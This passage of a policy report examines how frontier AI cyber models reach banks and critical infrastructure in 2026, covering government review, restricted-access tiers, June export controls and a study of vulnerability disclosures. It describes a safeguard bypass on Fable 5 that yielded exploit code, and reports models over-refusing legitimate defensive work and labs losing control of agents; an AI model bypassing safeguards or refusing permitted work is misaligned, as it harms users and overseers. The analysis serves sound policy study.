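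The time between the partners' access and general release matters more to a bank outside the partner group, and the order does not specify how long it must be. A developer could give the model to partners on Monday, sell it to everyone on Friday, and still comply with the order. The nondisclosure terms that protect the developer may also prevent officials from warning anyone else during those four days.

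The framework that the agencies wrote to carry out the order might fill this gap, but the White House has kept it private. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials met the 1 August deadline and then declined to disclose the contents, although the framework is not classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Later in August, the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The framework was still private on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026), and on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). As a result, there is no public list of covered models, and a bank can't tell whether the government has tested the one it is worried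 about.

Some critics, including the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, think the review is voluntary in name only. Reddy argues in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the government used the system within weeks to shape the release of two powerful models. The government did intervene in June, when the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on the 12th and lifted them on the 30th (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). Albergotti and Smith (2026) report in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the government released Mythos to some US companies on 26 June, while the controls were still in place.

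The June events happened at least a month before the White House finished the framework, and export controls rest on other laws. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the 12 June decision to a report from Amazon about a way to bypass the model's safeguards, and criticizes the lack of a formal test or agreed threshold. The events are good evidence that the government can change who gets a model at short notice, but poor evidence of how the review works.

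### Who learns the result

Hickok (2026) objects in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that developers can expect to learn how their own models score, but many security professionals at companies that run critical services cannot. She accepts that there is a reason to classify the benchmark, since adversaries could otherwise work out which exploits the government can and can't detect. That is a much stronger reason to hide the test questions than to hide from a bank's security chief that a model has crossed the threshold, particularly once customers can use the model.

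Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) points out that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Liu suggests that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory should assess the models first, and that NIST should publish criteria for trusted partners. An extra assessor would take time, but Liu considers the delay manageable because these centres already have secure facilities and defence contracts. Published criteria would help banks more, because a regional bank or a utility could then see whether it had any chance of qualifying and what it would have to give in return. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, the government may ask partners for sensitive information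 and a commitment to continued collaboration.

A US government statement of 2 December 2026 is one example of how much the government is willing to tell banks. In it, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that US developers had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but that they urged faster upgrades and named financial services among the critical sectors. The agencies did not identify the affected systems or set a timetable.

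The agencies had good reason to be vague, since naming a weak system before its users can replace it would help attackers, and naming the safe systems would reveal the weak ones by elimination. A bank can still use the warning to list every place where it relies on cryptography and to ask its suppliers for similar lists, but it can't tell from the warning which item to replace first. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that the NSA also spoke of a "significant threat" to encryption, so a bank has to plan around two official descriptions that differ in tone.

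### The meeting of 7 April

The best-known early warning to banks was a briefing at the Treasury on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Bank of America. The head of JPMorgan Chase was invited but could not attend. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, by Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, gives this list of attendees and says that the meeting produced no written record or public statement.

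JPMorgan probably lost little by this, because it was already a partner in Project Glasswing and could use the model. Some of the others soon could too. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* reports that Morgan Stanley's chief executive said later in April that his bank was working with a test version. The organisations with most to gain from a warning were absent: regional and community banks, the three companies that run most core banking systems, payment and clearing houses, and every power, water and health operator. A core provider could have used the day to prepare patches for hundreds of banks, which none of the five executives could do.

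The law is unsettled on whether the five could have told smaller banks. They could repeat anything in Anthropic's own announcement of that day, but it is unclear whether they could share what the officials added. If the agencies regard that as confidential supervisory information, a bank generally may not disclose it to outsiders without the agencies' permission. Otherwise, an executive could have called a smaller bank that afternoon. With no record showing which parts were confidential, a cautious lawyer would probably have advised saying nothing, even about facts that the Treasury would have been happy to share.

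### A procedure for such meetings

Shah is more concerned about the legal position of the banks that attended. If one of them later suffers a serious breach, shareholders could argue that the directors ignored a red flag, since Delaware courts can hold directors liable for a sustained failure to heed warnings about a company's central risks. Investors could also argue that the bank's public filings, which must disclose material cyber risks, left out something its chief executive had heard from two senior officials. Shah also says the Federal Trade Commission could claim that the bank's security was unreasonable given what it knew. That claim is weaker than he suggests, because the FTC Act excludes banks from the commission's jurisdiction, though not every company in a banking group. In each case, the parties would argue over what the officials said, without a written record to settle it.

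He proposes that the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issue joint guidance with CISA on four points:

- **When to call a meeting.** A credible assessment shows that a model is well beyond earlier tools at finding or exploiting flaws, someone has used it against software that supervised firms run, and the usual supervisory channels are inadequate.
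- **Who must come.** The chief executives of systemically important banks and of other financial institutions with that status, and of major energy and healthcare organisations that the agencies select.
- **What the agencies write down.** A summary, which they send to everyone who attended within a fixed period and may keep confidential.
- **What the firms do next.** They pass the summary to the board's risk committee, document their analysis and include the findings in their regular risk assessments.

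The Yale Journal on Regulation article responds to the objection that officials have good reasons to avoid written records. Litigants can demand the records in court, later officials may feel bound by them, and they limit what a supervisor can do next time. Shah replies that the agencies lost much of this freedom when they held the 7 April meeting, because each bank's lawyers are now deciding for themselves what the meeting required of the bank. This reply is persuasive about that meeting but less so about the next one, because officials who know their words will be summarized may say less or telephone the banks one by one.

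The proposal would also do little for anyone who does not attend. Its minimum list leaves out community banks and core providers, and only attendees receive the summary. With perhaps a page of extra drafting, the agencies could produce a second, shorter summary for attendees to forward to their suppliers and smaller competitors. Attendees would then know what they could safely repeat, a question the five chief executives faced in April.

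### Briefings and tests outside the United States

Supervisors in other countries had even less information. In April, most European regulators had not been able to test Mythos Preview, and some told reporters that they felt left in the dark, according to The Irish Times's account of the IMF and World Bank meetings. François-Louis Michaud, the new head of the European Banking Authority, said its response was only starting, though the authority had been hiring cyber specialists and could now supervise the main IT suppliers of EU banks. An executive at a large bank said the matter was serious if Anthropic's claims were true, but that it was too early to know.

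Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said at the same meetings that regulators would have to evaluate the threat rapidly. He also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and securities regulators from the G20 countries. The Irish Times reported in May that Anthropic had agreed, at his request, to brief the board's members on the weaknesses the model had revealed in the financial system's defences. The company had also agreed to give the European Commission a high-level briefing. But it had promised the White House not to distribute the model further for the time being.

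A briefing to the board could reach the supervisors of most of the world's large banks in one afternoon. Supervisors could use it to decide how urgently to write to their banks.

But the members include officials from China and Saudi Arabia as well as the United States, so Anthropic would presumably tell them little that it wasn't prepared to publish. Supervisors also couldn't use a briefing to check the company's claims. They would need their own evaluation access, or a partner that has it.

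The American review may make such partnerships harder. Conner lists as an open question whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, even AISI could lose early access to some US models, and banks everywhere would lose the public results they now rely on.

### What developers have promised

In a 2026 statement also signed by Google, Anthropic and dozens of other companies, OpenAI called for a collective effort to strengthen defences during what it described as a limited window. According to CPO Magazine, the companies asked developers to broaden responsible access to their models, pay for training and tools at critical infrastructure operators, and invest in authorised testing and private disclosure. Authorised testing could include rehearsals like the one described above, in which a bank measures its own detection rate.

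Security practitioners quoted in the article were unimpressed by the recommendations. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security thought that only the call to exchange technical signs of attack would have any real effect, and asked why such rich companies didn't offer threat feeds and security services free to those who can't afford them. Jake Williams of IANS Research saw a conflict of interest, because the laboratories issuing the warning had recently lost control of their own agents. Neither criticism shows that the recommendations are wrong, but they have no dates or budgets that a bank could plan around.

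The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September is more specific. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) reports that each signatory promised to let outside experts work alongside its developers and warn of problems. These experts might see a new cyber capability months before release, so they would be ideal finders in O'Brien and colleagues' scheme.

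So far the arrangements focus on oversight of the companies themselves. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the milestones that the White House announced in December. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, and an independent committee of its board is to review compliance by 31 January 2027. The controls concern whether models enter systems in unexpected ways, and none of the milestones involves telling a bank, a utility or a supervisor what a model can do. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, was still calling for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, according to Daily Sabah. To help defenders, the companies could let the auditors send CISA a short notice whenever a model in training passes an agreed level of cyber skill, and allow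 CISA to forward it to the sectors at risk.

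## Restricted access and who is left out

A bank can review its own code with a generally available frontier model. It may need the developer's approval for riskier work, such as proving that a flaw can be exploited or rehearsing an intrusion, and it always needs approval for models that the developer does not sell publicly. In April 2026 most banks could not apply to use Mythos Preview, because Anthropic chose the users itself. By December both Anthropic and OpenAI took applications from organisations that do security work, and Anthropic aimed to answer the simplest ones in two days. However, approval alone now doesn't guarantee help with a particular task, because each company has several tiers, and a model that helps with a task on one tier may refuse it on another.

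### Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, and JPMorgan Chase is the only bank among them. The others are Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners could use Mythos Preview to search source code, probe compiled programs, secure staff computers and test their own systems by attacking them. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, so price was not an obstacle for them at first.

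On 2 June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They came from industries mostly missing from the April group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications, and many were vendors whose code other organisations depend on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic says it looked for organisations whose code, if successfully attacked, could cause a catastrophe, and estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

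A water company with half a million customers would fall short of that threshold by a factor of 200. A vendor whose pump-control software runs in hundreds of water companies might reach it, and admitting the vendor first makes sense while access is scarce. But Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new participants, so the water company can't find out whether its vendor is in the programme unless the vendor tells it.

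In October Anthropic replaced this hand-picked list with an application process. Until then, its Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access, which relaxed the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models for approved security teams. Since 6 October the programme has had three tiers. All three include the Mythos models, and existing Glasswing members are moving to the highest. The table gives the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

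| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, imitating real attackers, developing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
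| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure as a test | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Anthropic considers Defense Access enough for most operators of critical infrastructure. Defense Access should let a regional bank check flaws in its mobile app if the bank can attest to multi-factor login and short-lived access keys. From 15 December, the bank also needs phishing-resistant login.

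A bank needs Red Team Access to rehearse an intrusion and measure its own detection rate. To qualify, it must name its testing team and the team's lead, show evidence of a security programme, and confirm background checks. It must also show that it has certified testers, published work or a redacted report of an earlier test. Few small banks employ such a team, so most would have to hire a testing firm that has its own approval. The firm needs a further approval to work for clients, and under those terms the bank receives a finished report but not the model's raw output.

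Two other rules could matter to a bank. Anthropic forbids denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic, on every tier, so a bank can't use these models to rehearse one against its own payment site. Members must also normally let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse. A bank that scans its code would therefore leave details of its unpatched flaws with Anthropic, and would have to include Anthropic's security in its risk assessment.

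### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI built its programme around identity checks and applications. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (7 May 2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary customers got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, and vetted defenders got the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group that protects critical infrastructure got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse less and did not expect to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5.

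The company illustrates the levels with a known flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. When a user asked for an exploit to check that a fix worked, the ordinary version refused and offered a scanner and detection rules instead. The middle level, for vetted defenders, wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable test server, but would not run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for running it against live websites and tested the tool on the local server. The middle level would therefore have served a bank well if it only wanted to know whether a patch works.

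Under its June rules, OpenAI considered an applicant's identity, risk, intended use and ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. The last factor favoured a software vendor over a rural hospital, which protects only its own systems. The rules also limited the programme to internal work, so a core banking provider could scan its own software but could not give its client banks access to the model. A contract did not guarantee approval to use GPT-5.5-Cyber.

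Trusted Access for Cyber now forms part of a larger programme, Daybreak. On 10 August, in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, along with a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been running into high refusal rates across the frontier models. A later help page from OpenAI sets out which models now refuse less on which tier:

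| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with one exception | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

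The exception for GPT-6 Astra covers Blue users whose organisation has Red approval for the same workspace. A bank with only Blue gets the same Astra as any other customer, and must do its more sensitive work with a weaker model such as GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference probably matters most when the bank tries to prove that a suspected flaw is real.

Cost is a smaller problem than it was. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* on 3 September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for operators of essential services. CNA's *OpenAI commits $1 billion to cyberdefense effort amid AI safety scrutiny* reports that the support would begin with US water utilities, grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and nonprofits, and extend to partner countries within weeks.

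### Who got in, and when

The largest American banks got access first. JPMorgan Chase had it on 7 April, and Morgan Stanley was working with a test version later that month. In Europe, the Spanish bank BBVA and the German firm Scalable Capital joined OpenAI's programme on 12 May, along with Deutsche Telekom, Telefónica and the British security firm Sophos, according to Ziyauddin's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Programme*. The day before, a European Commission spokesperson had said that OpenAI had offered the Commission open access to its cybersecurity features and that Anthropic had been less forthcoming.

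Anthropic's June expansion brought in the first sizeable group of utilities and hospitals. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times list of 14 countries, including France, Germany, Italy, Japan and India. The United Kingdom is not on it, but the list was incomplete. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) adds that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly got access.

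Small institutions were the last to get access, and US community banks had no subsidised route until September. Business News This Week describes the October alliance between their trade association and OpenAI as a "pathway" for eligible members, so each bank must still meet OpenAI's requirements. The alliance includes training and sessions where banks show what they have tried, which may help a bank with one security employee more than the model does. From October, a small bank in Portugal or Kenya could apply to Anthropic for Defense Access on the same terms as an American bank, but without the alliance's support.

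### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use either model, even an Anthropic employee in the United States.

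Accounts differ on whether access stopped for foreign users or for everyone. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) accurately describes the order as suspending access for foreign nationals, but its effect was wider. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic says it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. The company later explained that it could not reliably check a user's nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available, which suggests that Glasswing partners could still use Mythos Preview.

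The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the technique led the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All the models it tested could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others can easily repeat the comparison. If the comparison is right, attackers could already get everything the bypass gave them from other models.

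On 26 June a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained offline. DW reports that more than 100 companies and institutions regained access, and that the administration did not reveal how it vetted them. The same day OpenAI, at the government's request, limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

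Fortune (2026) noted at the time that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. Three days later the company disclosed that it had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic was then still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for the remaining Glasswing partners, including those abroad. In its 1 July update, Anthropic wrote that access to both models was restored but did not specify for whom.

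The legal basis for the directive is uncertain. Commerce relied on its power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown points out that the department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had also advised that using software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have had this power in June. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

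The episode means that a bank outside the United States can lose an AI tool overnight because of a decision by a government that does not supervise the bank and owes it no explanation. Signing up with both companies would only partly reduce this risk, since the US government influenced both releases in the same month. An open-weight model is a better backup because nobody can withdraw a copy the bank has already downloaded. But the bank would give up a lot of capability, since Kimi K3 was far behind Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

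This dependence also exists under the ordinary rules. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, and gives interbank transfer infrastructure as an example of its intended use. A European payment system operator that wants to test its system with this access would therefore in effect need American officials to agree. They may well agree, but they would learn which critical systems a foreign operator wants to test.

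Any US bank that used Mythos 5 also lost access in June and went two weeks without it. Until the second letter, a bank with foreign nationals on its security team had no assurance that those employees could ever use it again.

### Four premises behind restricted access

The argument for restricting access begins with the claim that the same skill serves attackers and defenders. Selling the model to everyone would therefore arm attackers as well as defenders, while locking it away would leave defenders without its help. The June dispute supports this claim. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, which is what a defender would ask.

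Safeguards have not removed the need to decide who gets a version that refuses less. If they could reliably separate harmful uses from defensive ones, nobody would need a list of approved users, and Fable 5 is the nearest thing to a test of this idea. Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, because some harmful ones look similar. The safeguards may be strong, but they also block legitimate defensive work, so a penetration tester would find Fable 5 frustrating.

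Restricting access also works only if attackers lack the capability for a time. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and AISI estimates a somewhat shorter lag for open-weight models. Attackers could get access sooner by stealing an account. If 200 organisations each had 25 approved users, and one in a thousand of those 5,000 people lost control of an account in a year, attackers would obtain five accounts. These numbers are invented except for the cap of 25, but they show why exclusion is not enough by itself. Developers also require secure logins and monitor use, to limit a thief's access to hours instead of months. This seems reasonable, although outsiders have no data on how quickly the developers notice a stolen account.

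The third premise, that the chosen firms can protect everyone else, matters most to regulated defenders. It is largely true of shared software. If Microsoft uses Mythos Preview to find a flaw in Windows and patches it, a credit union outside Project Glasswing is safer once it installs the patch. The launch partners maintain much of the world's shared software, and a few dozen vendors can do more for the credit union by fixing their own products than it could do with its own access to the model.

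This is much less true of what an organisation builds or configures for itself. No vendor will check a county hospital's firewall settings, or the code that links a bank's app to its core system. Vendors outside the programme are another gap, and a supervisor cannot check whether the programme covers the companies its banks depend on, because Anthropic keeps most participants' names private. A small country whose banks all use one domestic software supplier could be left out entirely without anyone noticing.

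Anthropic has not publicly explained the secrecy, but one plausible reason is that attackers could learn from a list of participants whose accounts are worth stealing and, from who is missing, whose code nobody has searched with the model. That reason doesn't apply to totals, so Anthropic could publish the number of participants in each sector and country. It could also give supervisors the names in confidence.

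Choosing who gets access also affects competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a source of advantage alongside talent, data and infrastructure, and that AI companies now help decide which defenders have it. If a large bank's security supplier is in the programme and a small bank's is not, the gap between the two banks widens even though neither bank applied for access. The developers can reply that a slower rollout to everyone would have protected fewer people. That was a good reply in April, when they had little experience vetting applicants, but it is weaker now that Anthropic aims to approve an application in two days.

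The dates cast doubt on the final premise, that the head start lasts long enough for defenders to use it. Mythos Preview went to its first partners by 7 April. Most utilities and hospitals in Project Glasswing had to wait at least eight weeks longer, until 2 June or later, and everyone else could apply for a Mythos model only from 6 October, six months after the first partners had access. On AISI's estimates, open-weight models would catch up with Mythos Preview between early August and early November. A water company that applied on the first day in October therefore had about a month left at best, and it would have spent part of that time learning to use the model. In June, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview at the time, which is at most one for every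 thousand that would probably need such tools.

This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because the water company also benefited from patches that vendors produced over the summer and could have applied for access to GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals as early as May. The head start also renews as long as each new closed model is well ahead of the open ones. But an attacker doesn't need the newest model to break into a network that nobody has checked, so a renewed head start does little for an organisation that has not yet used last spring's tools.

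Restricted access for the companies that write shared software was easy to justify in April, because their patches also helped many organisations that had no access to the model. But that argument gives a small operator little reason to expect protection for its own systems, and it weakens every month as a comparable open-weight model gets closer.

### Proposals to widen access

Published criteria are the simplest improvement, and Anthropic has partly adopted them. A testing firm can now see which certificates and registrations count as evidence, and a rejected applicant may reapply after seven days. The most consequential decisions still have no published criteria. Anthropic has given its reasons for the Glasswing expansion only in general terms, and the US government has given none for the 26 June list. A utility left off the list could not tell whether officials had judged it unsafe, thought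 it unimportant or never considered it.

Executive Order 14409 instructs CISA to ease small operators' access to security tools and, "where appropriate", to frontier models. The clause is useful because it names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, the kinds of operator that came last in both companies' programmes. It is also weak, because it does not oblige developers to admit anyone or specify which operators should get a model and on which tier. CISA could make the clause more effective by vetting these operators itself, for example by confirming that an applicant is a real hospital with a secure login system, so that each developer does not have to repeat the work.

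Shared services would help organisations that have no staff to run a model. Anthropic already accepts applications from firms that use Claude to do security work for customers, as long as the firms' own employees review the results. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software, including by patching flaws in widely used projects. A small bank whose mobile app uses the patched libraries would only need to install the update. A state banking association could also hire one approved firm to test 50 member banks in turn, covering the parts of each bank's software that only the bank can see.

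In its April announcement, Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be best placed to run large projects of this kind. Such a body could also take over choosing participants, which would answer some of the complaints about kingmakers. It would need its own security staff, and it would have to decide quickly, or the delay would harm defenders more than the present arrangement does.

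None of these proposals would have prevented the interruption in June. To prevent another, the Commerce Department could include the exception for critical operators in the first letter instead of issuing it two weeks later. Developers could verify in advance which approved users are foreign nationals, so that an order aimed at some users does not force them to cut off everyone. A foreign bank would still lose access to the model, so its supervisor should ask the developer and the US government for a notice period, and ask the bank how it would manage without the model.

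## What early access changed for those with and without it

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to large software makers, expecting them to fix flaws in code that everyone else runs. If this worked, the makers should have found more flaws than they would have without the model, fixed them, and left attackers with fewer to use. Thomas Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) tests all three steps with public records up to October 2026. Its evidence is good for the increase in flaws found, fairly good for the fixes, and weak for the effect on attackers. The evidence covers companies that write software, so its implications for the banks and utilities that run the software have to be inferred.

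### Firms with access and firms that could not have it

Most publicly known flaws have an identifier called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) and a public record that lists the publication date and the affected products. Mosk matched about 177,000 flaws published since January 2024 to the firms whose products they affect. He then used catalogues from CISA and the security firm VulnCheck to check which of these flaws attackers had used.

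Thirteen firms had early access: the twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May. Disclosures were also rising for other reasons, so Mosk compares these firms' flaws before and after April with those of 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from all its models. The terms also bar Russian firms, but the nine he could add had only ten flaws in the period and made no difference.

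He compares growth rather than totals. In a made-up example, a partner goes from 30 flaws a month to 90, while a Chinese firm goes from 5 to 7. The partner's count tripled and the Chinese firm's grew by a factor of 1.4, so the estimated effect of access is 3 divided by 1.4, or a little more than a doubling. The firms can differ in size, but the method only works if the partner's count would also have grown by a factor of 1.4 without the model.

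Nobody can directly observe how the two groups would have compared if the partners had not received the model. Mosk finds no significant divergence between the groups before the partners got it, and he finds no effect when he tests a pretend launch date of April 2025. He also looks for signs that China began to hide flaws after April 2026, which would have created a false gap, but Chinese disclosures rose from 157 to 193 a month. These checks are reassuring, but they can't rule out some other change that affected only the partners in the spring of 2026. One possible confounder is that Chinese firms also could not use OpenAI's models or Anthropic's ordinary ones, so the comparison partly measures the value of American models in general.

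The second comparison therefore matters more than its place in the study suggests. It uses 26 large firms outside China, including Oracle, Intel, Fortinet and five big American banks. These firms could buy the publicly available models. The comparison stops in May 2026 because some of them may have joined Project Glasswing in the June expansion.

### More flaws, and no slower fixing

The table gives Mosk's main estimates for the firms with access. The ranges are 95 percent intervals calculated from his standard errors. They are probably too narrow because only 13 firms had the model.

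| Outcome | Against Chinese firms | Against 26 large firms elsewhere, to May |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | +120% (+46% to +228%) | +40% (−5% to +107%) |
| High-impact flaws disclosed | +150% (+66% to +278%) | – |
| Share exploited within one month | −0.9 points from 1.4% (−1.8 to −0.1) | −0.6 points from 1.6% (−1.7 to +0.4) |
| Share exploited within three months | −0.8 points from 1.7% (−1.8 to +0.3) | −1.2 points from 1.9% (−2.2 to −0.2) |
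| Share already exploited at publication | −0.8 points from 1.2% (−1.6 to −0.1) | −0.9 points from 1.4% (−1.6 to −0.1) |

Before the launch, a firm in the programme disclosed about 29 flaws a month on average, so a 120 percent increase means about 36 more a month. The result doesn't depend on any single company. Leaving out Google, which affects the estimate most, lowers it to about 100 percent.

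The second comparison gives a much smaller increase, partly because it covers only the first two months after the launch, and most of the rise against the Chinese firms came later. Better tools in the comparison group probably also explain some of the difference. Mosk cites ExploitBench scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for GLM-5.2, one of the strongest Chinese models at the time. For an American bank that can already buy GPT-5.5, the most relevant question is how much Mythos Preview adds to it. The best available estimate is a 40 percent increase, but the true effect might be zero.

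Another check supports the smaller figure. When Mosk allows for the partners' access to Claude Opus 4.6 from February, his estimate of Mythos Preview's effect falls from 120 percent to about 63 percent. This may be too low, because the partners were already using Mythos Preview in March and he attributes part of that month's rise to Opus 4.6. It could also be too high, because he doesn't allow for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about two weeks after the Glasswing launch.

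The extra flaws included serious ones. The number that an attacker could use over the network without an account roughly doubled, as did the number of what Mosk calls complex weaknesses, such as a missing authorisation check. Crashes and automatic tests don't reveal complex weaknesses, so a reviewer has to understand what the program is supposed to allow. Finding more of them is the most encouraging result for a bank's own app, where a flaw that lets one customer open another's account may be a bigger worry than a memory error.

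The firms' own security teams found about four flaws a month per firm before access and 32 afterwards. The firms were not simply publishing old reports, since the median time between reserving an identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not change.

Those internal finds account for only about a third of the total rise in these firms' disclosures, though. Much of the rise came from individuals with no affiliation, who could not use Mythos Preview. Their finds went from about 11 flaws a month per firm to 33. Public AI models may have helped them, or the publicity may have drawn more people to search the same products.

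Mosk measures how fast vendors fix flaws using reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and records when it told the vendor. Before the launch, a fix typically took about 110 days. Vendors in Project Glasswing became no slower afterwards, and his data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Linux distributions, which pass fixes on to their users, still did so in a median of one day.

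Both measures include only flaws that somebody fixed and published. Anthropic reported on 22 May that it and about 50 partners had found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. The figures cover different organisations, but the gap is wide enough that a large backlog could exist without slowing the fixes Mosk can observe.

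### Where outside researchers went

Many vendors pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. Mosk follows 7,237 outside researchers who had found at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in that code than a researcher with no such history. The same researcher reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other non-Chinese firms' code as the one with no such history. Researchers were as likely to be active as before.

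Overall, the partners received about three times as many reports from outside, mostly from newcomers whom Mosk does not follow. He acknowledges that part of the drop among the older group may continue a decline that began in 2025.

Mosk suggests that the benefits of the model spread to other software as these researchers moved. The effect is probably real but small. The 981 researchers who had done most of their 2024 work on the partners' code each found an average of 0.02 flaws a month in other non-Chinese firms' products. At two and a half times that rate, or 0.05, the group would find about 30 more flaws a month, while thousands are published worldwide. Freelancers also usually can't get copies of core banking systems or waterworks' control software to search.

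### The same number of attacks among more flaws

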